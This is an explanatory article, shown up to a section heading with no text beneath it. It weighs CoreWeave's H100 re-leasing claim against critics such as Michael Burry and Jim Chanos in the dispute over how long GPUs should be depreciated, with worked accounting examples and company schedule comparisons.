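# CoreWeave's H100 re-leasing claim and the dispute over GPU depreciation

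## How GPU depreciation works and which schedules the companies use

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many calculations in parallel, and Nvidia supplies most of the GPUs that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia followed its A100 of 2020 with the H100 in 2022 and has since released faster generations. A company that buys these chips pays for them at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, which is called depreciation. The proper length of that period became a public dispute in November 2025, when the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of inflating their profits by depreciating chips over too many years, and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, cited his company's new contracts for older chips as evidence that GPUs keep their value.

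CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out GPU computing. It was founded in 2017 and has traded on Nasdaq since March 2025. It borrows to buy Nvidia GPUs and rents them out, mostly under multi-year take-or-pay contracts, in which customers pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives an average contract length of five years, up from four a year earlier, and $66.8 billion in revenue still expected from signed contracts. For 2025, CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $5.13 billion, interest costs of $1.23 billion and a net loss of $1.17 billion. It ended the year with about $21.4 billion of debt. Depreciation and a smaller item, amortisation, came to $2.45 billion, nearly half of revenue, so the number of years over which CoreWeave spreads its equipment costs strongly affects its reported results.

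### Useful life, economic life and physical life

An asset's useful life is management's estimate of how many years the company will use it, and the company spreads the asset's cost over those years. In *Depreciation of GPUs*, Usvyatsky (2025) stresses that under US accounting rules this estimate depends on how the company intends to use the equipment, so two owners of the same server can legitimately choose different useful lives. She also quotes the accounting firm PwC's guide, which describes depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation". Depreciation divides up what the company paid for a server and does not estimate what the server would sell for today.

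An asset's economic life is the time during which it earns more than it costs to run, regardless of the depreciation period its owner has chosen. A GPU's economic life ends when the rent no longer covers electricity, space and staff, or when the owner could earn more by using the same power for a newer chip. Its physical life, the time until the hardware fails, is usually longer. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google and Microsoft withdrew several older Nvidia models from their clouds seven to nine years after launch, and that none were withdrawn because the chips had stopped working. Many of the individual cards will have been younger, though, because those ages are counted from the model's launch.

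Residual value is what a company expects an asset to be worth at the end of its useful life, or at the end of a contract. Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, which charges an equal share of the cost each year:

annual charge = (cost − residual value) ÷ useful life

Book value is the part of the cost that the company has not yet charged.

### A worked example

Suppose a company buys $60 billion of equipment and expects no residual value. Over six years the charge is $10 billion a year. Over three years it is $20 billion. Suppose also that customers pay enough to leave $20 billion a year after running costs, and that they go on doing so for six years. Before interest and tax, the results look like this:

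| | Each of years 1 to 3 | Each of years 4 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers after running costs | $20bn | $20bn | $120bn |
| Profit with a six-year life | $10bn | $10bn | $60bn |
| Profit with a three-year life | $0 | $20bn | $60bn |

The useful life a company chooses in its published accounts affects how much profit it reports each year, but not the total. It does not change the cash spent on the equipment, because the company paid the $60 billion on the day of purchase. It also does not affect the US tax bill, because tax depreciation follows separate rules.

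If customers in the example stop paying after the third year, the equipment will have brought in $60 billion, exactly what it cost, and the company will have made no profit. It would have reported no profit if it had depreciated the equipment over three years. With a six-year life, it would have reported $10 billion of profit in each of the first three years, then faced a loss on the remaining $30 billion of book value. Critics of long useful lives have this error in mind, and no one can detect it from the first three years' accounts alone.

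The useful life CoreWeave chooses for its GPUs does not affect its adjusted EBITDA, a version of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which was $3.09 billion in 2025. The choice may still affect the company's cash payments. Fortune (2025) reported when CoreWeave went public that covenants in its debt require larger payments as its depreciation expense rises.

Residual value complicates comparisons between companies. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) points out that a firm planning to sell its equipment after three years should subtract the expected sale price before calculating the annual charge. If the owner of the $60 billion of equipment expected to sell it for $30 billion after three years, it would charge $10 billion a year, the same as an owner who planned to scrap it after six. Shortening the life from six years to three doubles the annual charge only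 if the equipment is worth nothing after three years.

*The Useful Lives of GPUs* (National Law Review, 2025), an abridgement of Usvyatsky's analysis, explains that straight-line depreciation is a choice, since US rules allow any systematic and rational method, including accelerated ones that charge more in the early years. One accelerated method weights each year by the number of years left. Over six years the weights are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 21, so the first year's charge on $60 billion would be 6/21 of the cost, or $17.1 billion, and the last year's would be $2.9 billion. A company that uses straight-line depreciation can therefore be right about how long its GPUs will last and still report early profits that are too high, if the GPUs earn most of their money in the early years.

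### Revising a life and writing an asset down

Companies review the useful lives of their assets as they gather experience. Under accounting rules, revising a useful life is a change in estimate, which applies from then on. The company spreads the asset's book value on the date of the change over the new remaining life and leaves earlier years' results as they were.

After two years on a six-year schedule, the same $60 billion of equipment has a book value of $40 billion. If the company then decides that the equipment will last only four years in total, it must charge the remaining $40 billion over two years, at $20 billion a year. On a four-year schedule from the start, it would have charged $15 billion a year, so the charge is $5 billion too low in each of the first two years and $5 billion too high in each of the last two. Cooper considers this one of the real weaknesses of depreciation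 figures, more serious than any doubt about the honesty of the estimates.

A company that corrects an error, by contrast, restates its past results. Usvyatsky writes that a useful life counts as an error only if it was unreasonable given the information available at the time, or if the company failed to follow the accounting rules. If GPUs turn out to last three years, a company that had reasonable grounds to choose six will have to raise its future depreciation charges, but it will not have misstated its past accounts.

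An impairment is a one-off write-down, and the US test for it is lenient. According to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), a company first compares the book value of a group of assets with all the cash it expects from using and disposing of them, without discounting future cash. It writes the assets down to fair value, meaning what a buyer would pay, only if the expected cash is less than the book value. Suppose the equipment in the example has a book value of $30 billion after three years and a buyer would pay $18 billion. If the company expects $32 billion of future cash, it writes off nothing. If it expects $24 billion, it takes an immediate $12 billion charge. The absence of impairments is therefore weak evidence that used GPUs are worth their book value.

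### The companies' schedules since 2020

The dispute centres on CoreWeave and the hyperscalers, which are very large data-centre operators: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. All five hyperscalers have lengthened the period over which they depreciate their servers in recent years, most of them more than once. Cooper describes a general move from three or four years to five or six.

The table lists the changes and, where the companies disclosed it, the effect on the first year's results. The figures for Amazon and Meta come from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, which both quote the companies' reports. The figures for CoreWeave and the current useful lives at Alphabet and Microsoft come from *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026), which compares annual reports.

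| Company | Useful life of servers | Date of change | Disclosed effect in the first year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Five to six years (technology equipment) | 1 January 2023 | Total expenses $20m lower | Sean |
| Amazon | Servers four to five years, networking five to six | 1 January 2022 | Depreciation $3.6bn lower, net loss $2.8bn smaller | Hudson Labs |
| Amazon | Servers five to six years | 1 January 2024 | Depreciation $3.2bn lower, net income $2.5bn higher | Hudson Labs |
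| Amazon | Some servers and networking equipment six to five years | 1 January 2025 | Depreciation $1.4bn higher, net income $1.0bn lower | Hudson Labs |
| Meta | Most servers and network assets to 5.5 years, from a range of four to five | 1 January 2025 | Depreciation $2.92bn lower, net income $2.59bn higher | Hudson Labs |
| Alphabet | Four to six years | Between 2022 and 2024 | – | Usvyatsky, Sean |
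| Microsoft | Now two to six years, after at least one extension | – | – | Sean, Cooper |
| Oracle | Now within the general range of five or six years, after at least one extension | – | – | Cooper |

CoreWeave's change in 2023 reduced its depreciation expense very little because it owned little equipment then. The same one-year difference would matter far more now. A five-year schedule would have added at most about $490 million to its expenses in 2025, when its operating loss was $46 million. That upper limit assumes that all $2.45 billion of the year's depreciation and amortisation came from equipment on a six-year schedule, but the total also includes other kinds of asset.

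In 2022 Amazon attributed its longer equipment lives to "continuous improvements in our hardware, software, and data center designs". But in 2025 it shortened the life of some equipment because of the "increased pace of technology development", especially in artificial intelligence and machine learning. The extra depreciation rose from $217 million in the first quarter to $392 million in the third as Amazon bought more equipment. The third-quarter figure equalled about 7% of the depreciation reported by its cloud division, AWS, for that quarter. Cooper notes that, alongside the shorter life, Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early.

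Meta, by contrast, raised the useful life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years on the same date, after an assessment completed in January (Meta, 2025). It forecast that the change would reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion, which was close to the actual reduction. Without the change, Meta's depreciation for the year would have been about $21.2 billion, so the reduction was roughly 14%.

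That is more than twice what a simple calculation would suggest. Meta had $68.4 billion of servers and network assets, at cost, at the end of 2024. Spreading that sum over 5.5 years instead of five lowers annual depreciation by only about $1.2 billion. Part of the difference must come from equipment that had been on a four-year life. Another part probably comes from the rule that a change in useful life applies to the remaining book value. Extending a server's life from five years to 5.5 cuts its annual charge by 9% if it is new, but by a third if it had one year left, because its remaining value is then spread over a year and a half.

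The effects disclosed by Amazon and Meta also cover different sets of equipment. Amazon included servers it bought during 2025, while Meta counted only those already in service at the end of 2024, so its figure leaves out the benefit on new purchases.

Cooper and Usvyatsky both reject some commentators' claim that the two moves prove managers can pick whatever useful life suits their earnings, because useful life depends on the owner's plans, and the two businesses do differ. Amazon rents servers to customers who can ask for newer ones, whereas Meta, as Rajgopal notes, does not rent computing power to outsiders and can move old chips to less demanding work of its own. This explanation is reasonable, but the companies disclosed too little to confirm it. Amazon did not identify the equipment it moved to five years, and Meta reported the outcome of its assessment without the evidence behind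 it. The moves also brought the companies closer together. Amazon went from six years to five for part of its fleet and Meta went up to 5.5 for most of its own, so these schedules are now six months apart.

Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it was extending the estimated lives of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, and expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in the coming year. The change had a larger effect on its reported capital expenditure. US accounting rules treat a lease much like a purchase if, among other tests, it covers most of the asset's life. With longer building lives, fewer of Microsoft's future leases will meet that test, and those that do not will be left out of reported capital expenditure. Fortune (2026) reported that this lowered the company's capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, with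 no change in the investment itself. The revision does not affect how long Microsoft expects its GPUs to last.

### Why a server schedule is not a GPU lifespan

None of these companies publishes a useful life for GPUs. Amazon's annual report for 2025, as reproduced on the filings site edgar.tools, gives a single range of five to six years for "servers and networking equipment". edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* lists $98.0 billion in the comparable category at the end of 2025. Alphabet's main category, "technical infrastructure", is broader. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of it, and data-centre land, buildings and related assets make up the rest, according to the extract from Alphabet's annual report on edgar.tools (2026).

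A server category includes machines built around ordinary processors, switches and other network gear, and some of this equipment can stay in service through several generations of GPU. International accounting standards require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life. US rules do not, and Cooper thinks early depreciation charges on AI equipment may well be too low as a result.

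Suppose, hypothetically, that the $60 billion of equipment consists of $36 billion of GPUs that will last four years and $24 billion of other hardware that will last eight. Separate schedules would produce annual charges of $9 billion and $3 billion, for a total of $12 billion a year over the first four years. A single six-year life would produce $10 billion a year. A single five-year life would also produce $12 billion, even though none of the equipment has a five-year life.

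The mix of equipment has also changed since the companies set these useful lives. Usvyatsky argues that when Amazon and Alphabet lengthened theirs between 2022 and 2024, they based the change on assumptions about whole fleets, in data centres where ordinary processors often dominated. She argues that companies may not have reviewed those assumptions as GPUs took a larger share. Companies have not yet started depreciating much of the new equipment, because depreciation begins only when an asset is put into service. Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025, up from $26.8 billion a year earlier.

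CoreWeave's six-year schedule is probably the closest of the published schedules to an estimate for GPUs, since the company's main business is renting them out. But the six years applies to all "technology equipment", with no separate useful lives for the A100 and the H100.

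## CoreWeave's H100 renewal and its later reports on older chips

Intrator made the claim to analysts on 10 November 2025, in CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said that the company's first contract for more than 10,000 H100s was nearing its end and that the customer had re-signed for the same equipment two quarters early, "at a price within 5% of the original agreement". He took this as evidence of the chips' long-term usefulness and the quality of CoreWeave's platform.

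Intrator gave CNBC a different account the same week. According to Wallstreetcn's *Is the trillion-dollar AI investment return exaggerated?* (2025), he said that CoreWeave's A100s were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, a customer immediately booked them at 95% of the original price. He said all his data indicated that the equipment was keeping its value.

### One event or two

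On the earnings call, Intrator described a renewal, in which the customer kept its chips and nobody else had a chance to bid for them. In his remarks to CNBC, he described a re-lease, in which the chips came back to CoreWeave and were leased again. A re-lease to a new customer would be better evidence of the chips' value, because a new customer has no existing set-up to protect and can compare CoreWeave's offer with others. But the CNBC remarks don't identify the second customer, which may have been the first one returning.

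The dates do not fit a single event. A contract two quarters from expiry in the third quarter of 2025 would have run until about the first quarter of 2026, so its chips could not have become available by mid-November. The prices also differ slightly, since "within 5%" could mean a little above the original price and 95% is below it. Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, told analysts on the same call that the company had also signed "a number of deals for older generations of GPUs" during the quarter, some with new customers and some for existing capacity.

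Still, both versions concern H100s, came in the same week and involve a gap of about 5%. A paraphrase could easily have turned an expiring contract into an expired one. They seem more likely to describe one event than two, though public sources don't confirm this. Only the renewal claim has a verbatim transcript and an approximate number of chips, so it is safer to treat the 95% figure as another version of the renewal claim than as separate evidence.

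The remark about A100s is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a chip can be fully booked if its price is low enough. CoreWeave had also just agreed to a contract that reserves capacity for Nvidia but lets CoreWeave interrupt Nvidia's use and resell the capacity to other customers, including smaller ones. Nvidia must still pay for whatever CoreWeave does not resell, and Agrawal said this removed the risk of that capacity sitting idle. If the reserved capacity includes older chips, some of their bookings reflect Nvidia's guarantee as well as demand from users.

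### What CoreWeave has reported since

Early in 2026, CoreWeave reported how prices had changed for whole generations of chips. In the *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), management said that the average H100 price in the fourth quarter of 2025 was within 10% of its level at the start of that year, and that the average A100 price had risen during 2025. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* gives the same comparison. Some other summaries wrongly said that the H100 price was within 10% of the original, which is a much stronger claim because the company's comparison excludes any fall between the chip's launch and January 2025. The average H100 price had probably slipped a little during 2025, since management contrasted it with the A100's increase.

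What the average price shows depends on which contracts it includes. If it covers every contract in force, it would have held steady in almost any market, because long contracts usually fix the price for years. If it covers only contracts signed in the quarter, it does measure demand, but it could also change with the types of contracts customers sign. Agrawal later told analysts that shorter contracts typically carry higher prices. The average A100 price could therefore have risen partly because more customers were signing for one year instead of three.

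The market for older chips tightened over the following months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour by March 2026, up almost 40% from a low of $1.70 in October 2025. CoreWeave raised prices across its range by about 25% in July, Agrawal said on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 11 August. He attributed the increase to strong demand and the returns customers were earning, and said the company was also passing on higher component costs. He did not break the figure down by type of chip. Customers with fixed-price contracts would pay the higher prices only when they renewed or bought more.

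On the same call, Intrator said that prices for earlier generations were "at or above where it was years ago". Agrawal, answering a question later, said only that they were at or above their levels of about a year before. Both statements can be true, but only Intrator's, if it holds for the H100, would rule out a large price fall since the chip's early years. Agrawal also said older Nvidia chips were largely sold out, citing a recent A100 contract that runs into 2029 "at an attractive price".

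When an analyst asked how much equipment would come up for renewal over the next few years, Agrawal replied that it was "a very limited part of our fleet". Nine months after the original claim, the company's evidence on renewals therefore still came from a small share of its chips.

Future renewals may also be harder to track, because CoreWeave no longer has to lease returning chips to a single customer. Intrator said that some go back into long contracts, some into shorter ones at higher margins, and some into the company's managed inference service. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and customers of this service pay for the model's output instead of renting particular GPUs. The service's annualised revenue had grown from $1 million to more than $100 million within a few months. An old chip that moves into this service may earn more than before, but it no longer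 has a rental price to compare with the original one.

CoreWeave published its next results on 10 November 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Quarterly revenue had risen 168% in a year to $3.66 billion, and the company raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion. This growth is poor evidence about older chips, because CoreWeave was adding new ones so quickly. Its active power, a rough measure of the equipment it runs, rose from about 590 megawatts in September 2025 to 1.5 gigawatts in June 2026. Investors had meanwhile become more wary of the company's debt, and yields on some of its bonds had passed 16%.

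### The age of a design and the age of a chip

Agrawal reminded analysts that the A100 dates from 2020, and Intrator drew attention to a contract for that 2020 design priced out to 2029. Those nine years are the age of the design. Depreciation depends on when a chip enters service, and CoreWeave did not say when that was for the chips in this contract. By January 2029, an A100 that entered service in January 2021 will have been in use for eight years, while one that started in January 2024 will have been in use for five and have a year left on its six-year schedule.

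Even so, the contract is the most useful of CoreWeave's later disclosures, because a customer has committed to paying for A100s several years ahead. If CoreWeave installed those chips in 2022 or earlier, they will have earned rent for more than six years when the contract ends. How much this supports the company's depreciation schedule depends on how many chips the contract covers and whether the rent comfortably exceeds their running costs, neither of which CoreWeave has disclosed.

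The same distinction limits the H100 claim. Nvidia launched the chip in 2022 and the original contract was due to end in about early 2026, so the GPUs had been in service for less than four years, and perhaps less than three when the customer renewed. The critics' doubts are about the later years of a six-year schedule. The renewal is evidence against the view that an H100 becomes nearly worthless after two or three years, but it doesn't show what the chip will earn in its sixth year.

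### How far the renewal supports a long life

CoreWeave has not disclosed the customer's name, the original or new price, the length of either contract or the exact number of GPUs. It has also not said whether the quoted price covers only the GPUs or includes storage, networking and software. If the new contract included services that the customer used to buy separately, the customer would be paying less for the chips at the same headline price. The customer may have been negotiating for newer equipment at the same time, and a buyer could accept a high price on old chips in return for a lower one on new chips. Nine of CoreWeave's ten largest customers had signed more than one agreement by then.

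Some features of the deal support CoreWeave's case. It was the company's first H100 contract of that size to approach expiry, so Intrator was not picking the best of many similar results. The customer also agreed to pay roughly the old price for H100s while CoreWeave was installing faster GB200 and GB300 systems, which belong to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

But the renewal came from one buyer, and its 10,000 H100s accounted for a little over 2% of the power CoreWeave was using at the time. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. A customer with 10,000 GPUs in one place may also value them differently from customers who need a thousand each.

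To move, this customer would also have had to find another large cluster, transfer its data, adapt its software and test everything before the old contract ran out. CoreWeave advertises a storage service with no charge for taking data out, which would remove the transfer fee but not the work or the risk of interruption. A customer might reasonably pay more than the market price to avoid that work and risk.

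Outsiders cannot tell whether this customer did so, because the original price is secret. The customer renewed in the third quarter of 2025, shortly before one-year H100 prices reached the $1.70 low that SemiAnalysis recorded. If it had been paying about $1.75, it renewed at close to the market rate, and the chips kept their price because they were cheap to begin with. If it had been paying $2.50, it agreed to a rate far above that of one-year contracts at the time. In that case, the premium must have been for something other than the bare chips, such as CoreWeave's services, the size of the cluster or avoiding a move.

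On the November 2025 call, Intrator said the main constraint was a shortage of "powered shell", or finished data-centre buildings with power connected, rather than of electricity itself. An H100 already running in such a building is worth more than the same chip in a warehouse, and a customer who expected capacity to be scarce had good reason to renew six months early. Old GPUs can go on earning high rents as long as new buildings and chips remain scarce, but the next renewal could be quite different if supply catches up.

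Scarce building space can also shorten a chip's economic life, because it gives the owner more reason to replace an old GPU with a newer one. CoreWeave's decision to keep leasing A100s into 2029 suggests that replacing them was not the better option. The reason may be high A100 rents, or only the difficulty of getting newer chips and preparing a building for them.

Agrawal also makes an argument that does not depend on renewals. He told analysts in August 2026 that a typical five-year contract repays the debt secured on the equipment and earns an attractive return within its first term, so anything the chips earn later is extra. On a six-year schedule with no residual value, a chip's book value when such a contract ends is one sixth of its cost, about 17%. If the customer pays in full, only that last sixth depends on finding another lease. The argument is good for chips on five-year contracts,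 but it does not cover the H100s in Intrator's example. Their first contract lasted less than four years, so at least a third of their cost must still have been on the books when it ended.

### What a renewal price implies about value

A simple calculation shows how much the missing terms matter. It assumes that a GPU has a six-year life and no resale value, and that its income after running costs arrives at the end of each year. It discounts future income at 10% a year, so $110 due in a year counts as $100 today.

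If the GPU brings in $100 every year, its six payments are worth $436 at the start. After three years the remaining three are worth $249, or 57% of the starting value. If income instead begins at $100 and falls by 30% a year, the payments are $100, $70, $49, $34, $24 and $17. They are worth $233 at the start, and the last three are worth only $64 after three years, or 27%. Straight-line depreciation gives a book value of 50% in both cases. (Comparing the figures in this way assumes that the buyer originally paid what the income was worth.)

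Under a long contract, by contrast, income stays level until the contract ends and the market sets a new price. Suppose the GPU rents for $2.00 an hour and costs $0.60 an hour to run, leaving $1.40. If the customer renews after three years at 95% of the original price, the rent falls to $1.90 and the income to $1.30. The 5% cut in rent reduces income by about 7% because the running costs stay the same. The chip's value then depends on how long the new rent lasts.

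| Income after running costs | Value after three years, as a share of starting value |
|---|---|
| Level for all six years | 57% |
| Level for three years, then a three-year renewal at 95% of the rent | 55% |
| Level for three years, then a one-year renewal at 95%, after which income falls 30% a year | 46% |
| Level for three years, then a one-year renewal at 95% and no income afterwards | 27% |
| Falling 30% a year from the start | 27% |
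| *Straight-line book value, for comparison* | *50%* |

A GPU renewed at 95% of the original price could therefore be worth more than its book value or only about half of it. The length of the new contract matters more than a few percentage points of price. With these running costs, a GPU renewed for three years at up to 14% below the original rent would still be worth at least its book value. If it were renewed for one year at the full original rent and earned nothing afterwards, it would be worth only 29% of its starting value.

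## The critics' case that useful lives are overstated, and the replies

Burry became famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. On 10 November 2025, the day of CoreWeave's earnings call, he argued on X that the hyperscalers were reporting too little depreciation. They had all lengthened the useful lives of their equipment, mostly to five or six years, and he saw no reason for this when they were buying Nvidia chips and servers on a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by a total of $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

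He also estimated that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its profits by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%, according to Roytburg (2025), in *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*. If those percentages are relative to the true profits, correcting the depreciation would cut reported profit by 21% at Oracle and 17% at Meta.

The accounting newsletter The Dig credits Burry with turning a niche concern into an industry-wide debate, something Amazon's decision to shorten the useful lives of some of its equipment had not done.

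### What the $176 billion depends on

Burry's post covered the product cycle, the longer useful lives and the results. He did not state in it which useful life he considered correct, how much he expected the companies to spend or how much of that spending would go on GPUs. Later accounts disagree about which useful life he considered correct. *The $176 Billion Accounting Question at the Heart of the AI Boom* (Friedman, 2026) gives his figure as two or three years, while Oninvest reports that he thought the real life hardly exceeded five.

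Suppose the five companies together buy $100 billion of equipment in each of the three years, charge a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase and use a six-year life. Their charges will be $17 billion, $33 billion and $50 billion, or $100 billion in total. With a three-year life, they would be $33 billion, $67 billion and $100 billion, or $200 billion in total. If three years is correct, the companies will have understated depreciation by $100 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other lives and levels of spending.

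| Correct life | Understatement, buying $100bn a year | Buying $200bn a year | Buying $300bn a year | Annual purchases that produce $176bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $150bn | $300bn | $450bn | $117bn |
| Three years | $100bn | $200bn | $300bn | $176bn |
| Four years | $50bn | $100bn | $150bn | $352bn |
| Five years | $20bn | $40bn | $60bn | $880bn |

If the correct useful life is three years, Burry's total is not excessive. Friedman puts the five companies' capital spending at roughly $300 billion in 2025, and Microsoft's forecast for 2026 is about $175 billion, though both figures include buildings. If the correct life is five years, the same total would require $880 billion of purchases a year. If spending exceeds what Burry expected in 2025, his estimate would rise even if his view of GPU lives stayed the same.

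The calculation leaves out equipment bought before 2026, which makes the totals somewhat too high, because a three-year schedule would already have finished charging for the oldest equipment. It also shows that the problem comes from growth in purchases. If purchases stayed level, a six-year schedule would catch up by 2031, and both schedules would then charge $100 billion a year. Half of the gap over the three years falls in 2028, the year for which Burry gave his company figures.

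Roytburg cites a 2025 calculation by The Economist that three-year schedules would lower the five companies' annual pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8%, and that two-year schedules would double the reduction. The $26 billion figure is less than half of Burry's yearly average of $59 billion, probably because he included equipment the companies had yet to buy. The Economist also suggested that matching depreciation to Nvidia's pace could take $4 trillion off their market value. That would happen only if investors priced the shares on reported profits without adjusting for depreciation. Friedman notes that Amazon's shares did not collapse when it shortened its schedule and Meta's did not soar when it lengthened its own.

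Jim Chanos, a short seller who profits when share prices fall, had made a stronger claim about Meta in July 2025. DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes his view that a true chip life of two to three years would undermine most of the company's profits. The effect calculated from Meta's accounts is smaller. Meta had $98.0 billion of servers and network assets, at cost, at the end of 2025. Shortening their useful life from 5.5 years to three would add about $15 billion to annual depreciation, roughly a fifth of that year's pre-tax profit. Shortening it to two years would add $31 billion, or about two fifths. Both figures favor Chanos's claim because they count every server and switch as an AI chip.

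### From product cycle to economic life

The weakest step in Burry's argument is inferring a chip's useful life from Nvidia's release schedule. A new GPU lowers an old one's value only as far as it lowers the price of the work the old one does. Suppose an old GPU rents for $2.00 an hour and costs $0.60 an hour to run, and a new one does three times as much work in an hour. If the new GPU rents for $6.00, the work costs the same on either chip, and the old one can still rent for $2.00. If the new one rents for $4.50, the old one can charge only $1.50, and its income after running costs falls from $1.40 to $0.90. That income reaches zero only when the new one's rent drops to $1.80.

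How long the old GPU can cover its running costs depends on how fast the price of its work falls. It will stop covering them after a little more than three years if the price falls by 30% a year, and after more than five if it falls by 20%. Frequent releases of new GPUs probably make the price fall faster, but scarce supply and growing demand can hold it up for years.

Defenders of long depreciation schedules add that owners can move a GPU to other work as it ages. MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground*, written by an investor who holds the opposite position to Burry's, describes a "value cascade" in which the newest chips train the most advanced models, the previous generation moves to demanding inference, and older chips do bulk work where speed hardly matters. YouTube, for example, might process its new videos overnight to produce a numerical description of each for search and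 recommendations. Nobody is waiting for the result, so A100s that the company already owns can do the job more cheaply than ordinary processors.

According to MBI Deep Dives, Burry answers that past experience no longer applies because Nvidia now releases new chips every year and each generation is much more efficient. Running an old GPU may then cost more in electricity and space than doing the same work on a new one. In Roytburg's article, Jim Morrow, founder of the investment firm Callodine Capital, makes a related point by comparing old GPUs to a 2018 laptop that still runs but struggles with current video software. Morrow told Fortune that he held no technology shares, and he would benefit if their prices fell.

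Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, puts the economic life at only one or two years. He argues that strong demand for H100s is misleading because a handful of companies use investors' money to subsidise computing for their users. Subsidised customers still pay real rent, so his argument does not show that the chips have already lost their value, but it suggests that rents could fall suddenly if the funding stopped, even without a better chip on the market.

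Morrow also says that $35 billion of GPUs waiting for electricity lose about $1 billion in value a month, which implies a life of just under three years. Companies record no depreciation on the chips until they enter service. A GPU that waits a year for power and then starts a six-year schedule will finish it seven years after its purchase. This criticism holds whatever the right useful life is, though the size of the effect depends on how long the chips wait.

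### The charge of fraud

Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, quotes Burry calling the extension of useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". But fraud normally means knowingly misleading someone, and the companies announced the changes. Parker collects their statements in *The Useful Life Question*. Microsoft told investors in July 2022 that extending the useful life of its servers from four years to six would add about $3.7 billion to operating income in the following year. Alphabet predicted that its own change would reduce depreciation by $3.4 billion in 2023 and later reported a reduction of $3.9 billion. Anyone who distrusted the new schedules could subtract those amounts from operating income.

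The dates also make a plan to hide the cost of AI less likely. Microsoft announced its change four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI chips were a much smaller part of its spending. The companies' decision to keep long useful lives as they bought more GPUs is easier to criticise. Morrow alleges that they changed their schedules deliberately to keep the spending out of their income statements, but Roytburg reports no internal document or testimony supporting this. Meta's longer lives do raise its early profits, as she points out, but this does not prove Burry's totals.

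Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, does not endorse those totals without a full model linking each year's purchases to each company's depreciation schedule. He criticizes the companies' disclosures. Companies must report how a new useful life affects the current year's results, but they need not forecast its effect on later years. They also group GPUs with longer-lasting equipment. When a company moves old chips to less demanding work, the chips' useful life depends on an assumption about that work that investors cannot test. Parker therefore wants companies to publish a separate useful life for each type of equipment and explain the evidence for it.

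Like other commentators, he goes too far in treating the opposite moves by Amazon and Meta as proof that economics did not drive the estimates. But his narrower objection fits the evidence better than the charge of fraud does. The schedules are public estimates, and outsiders have too little information to judge them.

### Chanos's calculations on CoreWeave

Chanos, who had predicted the collapse of the energy company Enron, applied similar arithmetic to CoreWeave in August 2025. He divided its $19.2 billion of capital employed by annualised charges of $2.548 billion, which gives about 7.5 years. At first sight, CoreWeave appeared to be spreading its costs over more than the six years it disclosed.

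The two figures do not cover the same assets, however. Capital employed usually means total assets less short-term liabilities, so it includes equipment not yet in service, which carries no depreciation charge and lengthens the result. If $3.9 billion of the total, about a fifth, was not yet in service, the rest would give exactly six years. That is quite possible for a company growing as fast as CoreWeave. Capital employed also counts equipment after past depreciation, whereas the annual charge is a share of the original cost, which shortens the result. The 7.5 years is therefore not a reliable measure of CoreWeave's schedule.

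Intrator had told CNBC's *Mad Money* that customers were willing to rent GPUs for six or seven years. Webull's *Short Seller Jim Chanos Warns CoreWeave's GPU Economics Could Mean 0% Return* describes Chanos's reply in October. He spread $19.1 billion of average capital over seven years, for a cost of $2.729 billion a year, which he said left CoreWeave with no return on its investment. Idle equipment distorts this calculation too, since it adds to the capital before it brings in revenue.

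Asianet Newsable reports that in November, after CoreWeave's third-quarter results, he made an even more generous assumption, a ten-year life for $20 billion of GPUs. He also assumed annualised adjusted EBITDA of $3.4 billion and annualised interest of $1.2 billion. Depreciation would then be $2 billion a year, leaving a pre-tax profit of $0.2 billion. With the same figures, CoreWeave would lose $1.1 billion on its six-year schedule and $4.5 billion on a three-year schedule.

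These calculations are more damaging than the August one because they assume a longer useful life than the company claims. They suggest that CoreWeave's GPUs could last a decade and still barely pay for themselves after interest. They do not show that six years is the wrong useful life, and they use figures from a quarter in which CoreWeave was paying interest on equipment that had not yet earned anything. CoreWeave responds with Agrawal's point that a typical five-year contract repays the debt on its equipment.

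Chanos said in Benzinga's *Nvidia's Depreciation Time Bomb* that with a three-year life, a company would have to charge a third of its spending as depreciation every year. He considered Oracle the most exposed of the large companies because it was not yet earning its cost of capital on AI. Burry's percentage was also higher for Oracle than for Meta, which fits Chanos's view because a company with thin profits has less room for extra depreciation.

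### Nvidia's reply and Burry's rejoinder

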